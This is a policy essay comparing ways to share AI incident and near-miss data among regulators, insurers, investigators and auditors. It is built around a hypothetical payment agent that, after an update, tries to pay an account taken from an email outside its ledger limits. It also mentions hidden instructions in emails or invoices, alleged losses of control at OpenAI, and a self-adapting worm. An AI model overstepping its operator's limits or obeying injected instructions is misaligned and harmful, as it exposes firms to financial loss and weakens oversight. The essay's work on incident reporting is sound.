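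An AI agent's activity may look like an ordinary user's, which makes it harder to notice than a bird strike, which often leaves a dent. Neither Hugging Face nor the Philadelphia police could tell at first which developer's model was involved. GovAI therefore recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. Victims would then know whom to ask for the logs, and developers would have less reason to expect that an unreported incident would stay hidden.

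## Which data-sharing designs could close the gap?

When a developer reports an incident, the recipient of the report largely determines who learns from it. Researchers and policymakers have suggested five main designs. The proposals rarely specify who would pay, so the table lists the most likely payer for each.

| Design | Who submits | What they submit | Who sees it | Who pays | How somebody checks it |
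|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to a regulator | Developers, perhaps also deployers and victims | A short account of each qualifying incident | Officials; the public gets summaries | Taxpayers, and developers in staff time | Officials ask questions or demand records |
| Insurers' database | Insurers, from claims and customers' reports | Standard fields on the system, cause and loss | Member insurers | Members | Claims staff investigate before they pay |
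| Risk bureau | Insurers | An estimate of risk and its margin of error | Members, who see only the combined estimate | Members | The bureau compares estimates with later claims |
| Independent investigation | The developer and affected organisations | Logs, change history and interviews | Investigators; the public gets a report | Government, or a levy on developers | Investigators compare separate records |
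| Accredited access | The developer, by opening its systems | Whatever the accreditation rules cover | The auditor or insurer; others get a verdict | Usually the developer | The auditor draws its own samples |

### A payment that never left the firm

Suppose the bookkeeper has told its agent to pay only the accounts in its ledger. Two days after the developer updates the model, the agent prepares a £48,000 payment to an account number it found in an email. The bookkeeper's payment software finds that the number isn't in the ledger and blocks the payment, so nobody loses money. The update has made the agent prioritise account numbers in emails over those in the ledger, and 2,000 firms use the same agent, some without the software check.

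Whether this counts as a reportable near miss may depend on whether a fraudster hid an instruction in the email, and the bookkeeper would see the same blocked payment either way. In October 2026 NIST, NSA and CISA, three US agencies responsible for technical standards and cybersecurity, published voluntary guidance called *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, even if nobody outside is affected. A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The guidance lists unauthorised financial transactions among its examples, so the blocked payment probably qualifies. But it probably would not if a fraudster had hidden an instruction in the email, because under the guidance an agent that obeys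 an attacker counts as acting on instructions.

Trout and colleagues list the fields that a shared database should contain. The bookkeeper could fill in most of them, but not the ones that explain the event:

| Field | Entry for the blocked payment | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain summary | Agent prepared a payment to an account outside the ledger | Bookkeeper |
| System type, model and version | Payment agent, version released on Monday | Developer |
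| Deployment | In use by a customer | Both |
| Type of harm | None; potentially financial | Bookkeeper |
| Estimated loss | £0; up to £48,000 if the check had failed | Bookkeeper |
| Organisations involved | Bookkeeper, client, supplier, developer | Bookkeeper |
| Root cause | The update changed which source the agent trusts | Developer, if it looks |
| Forensic data | Tool calls, redacted transcript, written reasoning | Partly each |
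| Dates, place, sources and case number | Wednesday, at the bookkeeper's office | Bookkeeper and database |

The list is preliminary, and I would add two fields. The first is the amount of use, such as the number of payments the agent made that month. Trout and colleagues cover usage separately, through partnerships with model providers. The second is the safeguard that stopped the event. An insurer that knows the ledger check worked can offer a discount to firms that install one.

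Every extra field adds work for small deployers. If the bookkeeper has ten near misses a month and each form takes 45 minutes, it spends 90 hours a year on reports that mostly help other people. Reviewers of Trout and colleagues' paper raised this problem and suggested that an AI reporting system should stick to general types of agent failure, leaving the details of each trade to existing industry systems. Software could also draft the form from the payment log for a clerk to check. But somebody still has to decide whether the bookkeeper or the developer files it. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as future work. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US administration's term for advanced AI.)

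### Reports to a regulator

California and the EU already make some incident reports compulsory, but their thresholds exclude most incidents. In a September 2026 GovAI brief, Zaheed Kara proposes extending compulsory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Kara argues that otherwise future incidents could reveal important safety failures without anyone having to report them. The California government's November recommendations, announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), would also expand incident reporting and would let the state order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency.

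In the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's SB 53, Singer and colleagues call the law's approach "trust but verify". Developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check those claims. The report lists the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

Triage becomes harder if near misses are reportable. If each of the 2,000 firms had two near misses a month, the regulator would receive 4,000 reports a month about one product. An analyst who read 20 a day would read about 400 a month, so the regulator would need ten analysts for that product alone. It would also need a way to rank the reports, and the federal guidance leaves a common severity score to future work.

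In its paper on AI insurance, CSIS proposes four steps: an incident database at NIST, a working group of state and federal officials on AI exclusions, a federal backstop for catastrophic losses, and licences for independent verifiers. The database comes first because the other steps depend on its data. Companies would report near misses and routine incidents voluntarily, in return for confidentiality and a safe harbour, but the law would require them to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a similar proposal, which would require companies to report events such as deaths and let them report near misses voluntarily.

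Voluntary reporting might work for the bookkeeper, which has little to lose by reporting one blocked payment. It is less likely to work for developers. Trout and colleagues doubt that any voluntary system will persuade developers to share near misses that could hurt their reputation, yet they recommend compulsory disclosure only for severe incidents. A reasonable compromise would be to require a full report of any near miss that could have caused severe harm, and a quarterly count of the rest alongside the amount of use. Reporting 400 blocked payments out of three million, for example, would take little work and would let the regulator calculate a rate.

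CSIS finds a "remarkable consensus" behind its database, citing the Brussels think tank Bruegel, the Illinois legislature, Trout and colleagues, and two academic critics of insurance as a regulator. These sources agree that somebody should collect incident data but disagree about who should see it. Bruegel wants a public registry, Trout and colleagues want anonymised data that insurers can use, and Illinois requires reports to the state. An insurer could price a policy from an open registry but not from reports that stay in a government office. Officials may hesitate to pass reports on even where the law allows it. Under the text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, they must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security.

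### A database run by insurers

Trout and colleagues want insurers and reinsurers to build a shared database from public reports, claims and private information about their customers. They argue that the database could combine the detail of companies' own records with the breadth of public databases. Insurers with the best data would probably earn slightly lower margins, but Trout and colleagues expect a larger market to make up for this.

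A pool can reveal a fault that no single insurer would notice. Suppose Monday's update gives each firm a 2 per cent chance of a near miss that week, compared with 0.1 per cent in a normal week. An insurer that covers 50 of the firms has a good chance of seeing nothing:

(1 − 0.02)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

A pool that covers 1,000 firms would expect 20 near misses instead of the usual one, and somebody would investigate.

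This works only if the pool includes near misses, and the bookkeeper has no reason to file a claim for a payment that was blocked. Its policy could require it to report blocked payments, but it would worry that reporting them honestly might raise its premium. The insurer could promise not to raise the premium because of a near miss that a working safeguard stopped. It would still have trouble checking the reports, because claims staff investigate before they pay a claim, and nobody normally investigates an event that cost nothing.

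Two precedents show that insurers can pool data, but the evidence that pooling helps is much stronger for one than for the other. Cyber insurers kept their incident records separate for years, which Trout and colleagues think contributed to narrow policies, low limits, disputes over claims and volatile prices. In 2021 major insurers formed CyberAcuView, which combines its members' data and gives them the analysis. Its effect is hard to establish, because Trout and colleagues describe several improvements in cyber insurance, including agreement on minimum security measures, but don't link any of them to CyberAcuView. Governments had also started to require incident reports in critical industries during the 2010s, which may have contributed to the improvements. Cover remains thin, and in the average breach insurance pays for only 28 per cent of an insured company's losses.

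The Closed Claims Project, a pooled study of anaesthesia claims, has a better record. Malpractice insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists started it after premiums rose in the 1970s. Patient deaths fell tenfold, and the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56 per cent in the 1970s to 32 per cent by the 1990s. Anaesthetists' premiums also fell substantially, even though the average payment per paid claim rose.

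The fall in the share of severe claims is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks, because the share also falls when minor claims rise. Suppose there were originally 100 claims, 56 of them severe. The later share could mean that severe claims fell to about 21 while minor claims stayed at 44, or that minor claims rose to 119 while severe claims stayed at 56. The fall in deaths makes a real improvement much more likely, though Trout and colleagues' figures don't include a comparison group of hospitals that ignored the project's advice. Trout and colleagues report that experts widely regard the project and similar work by mutual insurers as a major cause of the improvement. The project is therefore good evidence that claims can guide prevention, but we can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from pooling.

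AI insurers would need faster results. Lawsuits often end months or years after an incident, according to Trout and colleagues, and by then the developer may have replaced the model several times. Findings about a particular model version go out of date sooner than findings about how doctors should check a patient's breathing.

Trout et al. and CSIS both expect less resistance to sharing AI data than cyber data, because much of the AI data would be useless to an attacker. That is true of error rates, but not always of detailed incident reports. In one of CSIS's examples, an AI system approved a fraudulent invoice. If the invoice contained a hidden instruction, a detailed report would describe a working attack. Members could share the error rate and type of failure immediately, and withhold the exact instruction until the developer had fixed the fault.

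US insurers can already pool claims data under the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which partly exempts insurance from federal antitrust law. Agreements on policy wording or minimum safeguards carry more legal risk, so Trout and colleagues want reinsurers, industry bodies and regulators to organise them. Regulators could also use some of insurers' data. CSIS notes that each state commissioner sees only the filings in one state, so nobody can see nationwide which AI losses businesses can insure.

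Developers have their own sharing arrangement, but insurers would probably stay outside it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share information about exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to models and dangerous capabilities. The institute found the details of its use unclear. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes this kind of continuing exchange from formal reports to government. The slides list industry, researchers and government as the key participants in such exchanges.

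### A bureau that shares only estimates

A risk bureau like the one in the Italian simulation would let insurers learn from one another without exchanging records. Each insurer could submit the number of payments per 10,000 it expects the bookkeeper's agent to misdirect, with a margin of error, and get back one combined figure.

This protects privacy and trade secrets better than the other designs, since the bureau never receives an invoice or a transcript. It is a poor way to spread a warning, though. Suppose ten insurers with equally precise estimates each expect one error per 10,000 payments. After the blocked payment, the bookkeeper's insurer investigates and raises its estimate to four. The combined figure becomes:

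(4 + 9 × 1) ÷ 10 = 1.3

The other nine insurers see a small increase and don't learn that Monday's update caused it. If the new version does fail four times as often, they will keep charging too little until their own customers have losses.

A bureau can also only pool information its members already have. Italian insurers knew a good deal about their drivers, but AI insurers know little about the agents they cover. If all ten insurers based their estimates on the same test results from the developer, the combined figure would look precise but repeat any error in the tests. The bureau would be more useful if developers also sent it usage counts and details of model updates.

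The bureau could compare its members' estimates with later claims and give less weight to insurers that were often wrong. An insurer that submitted careless estimates would lose influence but still receive everyone else's, so the bureau might also have to make access depend on accuracy. Competition authorities would probably worry that sharing estimates could lead insurers to charge the same price. To reduce that risk, the bureau could circulate only the expected loss and leave each insurer to add its own expenses, profit and charge for uncertainty.

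### Investigators for severe incidents

GovAI wants the law to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Developers would have to preserve specified data and plan how to fix what failed. The changes would then be verified and the lessons shared with other developers. GovAI notes that EU rules currently require neither an outside investigation nor routine sharing of lessons across the industry.

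Investigators can find causes that don't fit on a form. They can interview staff and compare the developer's records with the victim's, as the two companies' own teams did after the Hugging Face breach. But they need the evidence to still exist. According to Hoefer, the federal guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did, and stronger controls before the systems run again. It also recommends that organisations set up channels for affected outsiders to report incidents. All of this is voluntary, whereas GovAI's proposal would make preserving data compulsory.

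Time and money limit how many incidents investigators can take on. METR's investigation at OpenAI took 18 person-days on site and about $400,000 of model access. Investigating 80 incidents the same way, roughly the number of losses of control that California alleges at OpenAI, would take 1,440 person-days and about $32m of model access. A levy on large developers could pay for that, but most of the incidents probably wouldn't justify such a detailed investigation.

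The blocked payment almost certainly wouldn't qualify on its own. It might if hundreds of firms reported the same fault, but investigators would first need another system to collect those reports. The investigators' own report might also arrive after the developer had withdrawn the faulty version. An early bulletin that named the affected version and a temporary precaution would help insurers and deployers more than a complete account six months later.

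Hoefer points out that a candid report can also help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what a company knew and when. Developers may therefore cooperate less as the reports become more useful. A narrow safe harbour for what staff tell investigators would reduce this problem.

### Standing access for auditors and insurers

An accredited auditor could examine a developer's records without waiting for an incident. CSIS supports doing this through independent verification organisations (IVOs), expert bodies that a government licenses to check AI systems against measurable standards. The non-profit Fathom developed the IVO idea and sponsored CSIS's paper, so CSIS isn't a neutral judge of the idea.

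Connecticut passed the first such law that CSIS describes, in June 2026. From July 2027 the state may license up to five IVOs in a pilot. Participation is voluntary for companies, and a system's verification carries defined weight as evidence in civil lawsuits. California's governor has signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for IVOs, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. California's November recommendations go further and would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

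The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, gives the clearest account of access. Developers of cutting-edge models with more than $500m in annual revenue would have to hire a licensed verifier within a year and again every six months. Developers would also have to provide unredacted material promptly, subject to trade-secret protection. Officials could order an extra audit after a critical safety incident, and each violation could cost up to $1m a day.

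An auditor with that access could find Monday's fault by taking a random sample of blocked payments and comparing them by model version, but only if the logs still existed. If a developer deletes its logs after 30 days and the auditor visits twice a year, the auditor sees logs for only about 60 days a year. A fault that appeared and disappeared outside those days would leave nothing to sample, so even a strong right of access needs something like GovAI's rule on preserving data.

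Legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that developers who choose and pay their verifiers could shop for a lenient one, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2007–08 financial crisis. CSIS replies that the state would license IVOs and that the Connecticut and Ohio bills ban IVO staff from working for the companies they verify or owning shares in them. Ohio's bill would also remove a company's legal protection if it had misled the verifier. These rules help but don't fully answer Weil's objection, because a developer in Connecticut could still choose among as many as five licensed firms, and a verifier can depend on a client's fees without owning its shares.

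Insurers can also get access by contract. AIUC makes cover conditional on certification against its own standard, and outside evaluators check compliance every quarter. Trout and colleagues expect insurers to move later to data feeds from model developers and cloud providers, much like telematics. The bookkeeper's insurer could use such a feed to see how many payments the agent made and whether the ledger check was on, without any work by the bookkeeper. But the insurer would get the data for itself, and a large insurer could probably negotiate better access than a small one.

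### What each party learns from the blocked payment

| Design | Insurer | Regulator | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to a regulator | At most, one more event in a published total | Nothing at present; the event, if the law covered minor near misses | Nothing, unless it can compare filed reports with the developer's log |
| Insurers' database | That several firms had the same near miss after the same update, if policies require reports | Nothing, unless insurers pass it on | Nothing, unless a member hires it |
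| Risk bureau | A slightly higher expected loss, with no cause | Nothing | Nothing |
| Independent investigation | The cause, in the unlikely event that investigators take the case | The cause and perhaps the evidence | The cause, and a pattern to look for at other developers |
| Accredited access | A certificate, or the data itself if the insurer has its own access | Whatever the verifier has to report | The fault, how many firms it affects and whether the developer noticed |

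The other 1,999 firms aren't in the table, although they need the warning most urgently. A firm without a ledger check could lose £48,000 on Thursday. An insurers' database might detect the pattern first, but its members would have to warn their customers and tell the developer, which can withdraw the update. The federal guidance recommends that developers coordinate with affected parties and share information publicly, but a developer can't do either if it hasn't noticed the fault. Whoever runs a shared system would therefore need permission to send warnings before anyone has confirmed the cause.

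One design can also supply data for another. CSIS wants verifiers' findings to go into the NIST database, where a cluster of reports could prompt an investigation. A common case number would stop one blocked payment from appearing as separate events in the bookkeeper's report, the insurer's record and the auditor's findings. But it would also make an anonymised report easier to trace to the bookkeeper, so the body that issues the numbers should keep the names separately.

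### Open-weight models

All five designs work less well if the bookkeeper downloads a model and runs it on its own computer. The developer can't see the payments or the errors and may not know the bookkeeper exists. An auditor with full access to the developer would find training records and test results but no logs of the bookkeeper's use. Matias and Zhang therefore recommend reporting that covers the whole deployment supply chain. That chain could include the company that turned the model into a payment agent, the cloud provider that runs it and the firm that uses it.

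Matias and Zhang's memo responds to New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers partly according to the computing power used to train a model. They argue that regulators should also consider how independently a system acts, which tools it has and where people use it. They cite University of Toronto researchers, who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. A criminal who released such a worm would not report it, so regulators would depend on reports from victims and security firms.

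Insurers might learn more than regulators about ordinary business use of these models, because a policy can require an insured business, such as a bookkeeper, to keep logs and report failures regardless of who made the model. But the insurers' data would omit firms without insurance, and small firms that run free software may be less likely to buy it. Matias and Zhang recommend infrastructure that makes reporting easier, which would help these firms most. For example, a payment agent could include a button that sends a draft report.

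The amount of use would remain largely unknown. A developer that runs its own model can count every payment request, but for a downloaded model the closest public figure may be the number of downloads, and one download could go unused or be used for a million payments. An insurer could ask its own customers for their totals and calculate their incident rate, but nobody could calculate the rate for all users of the model.
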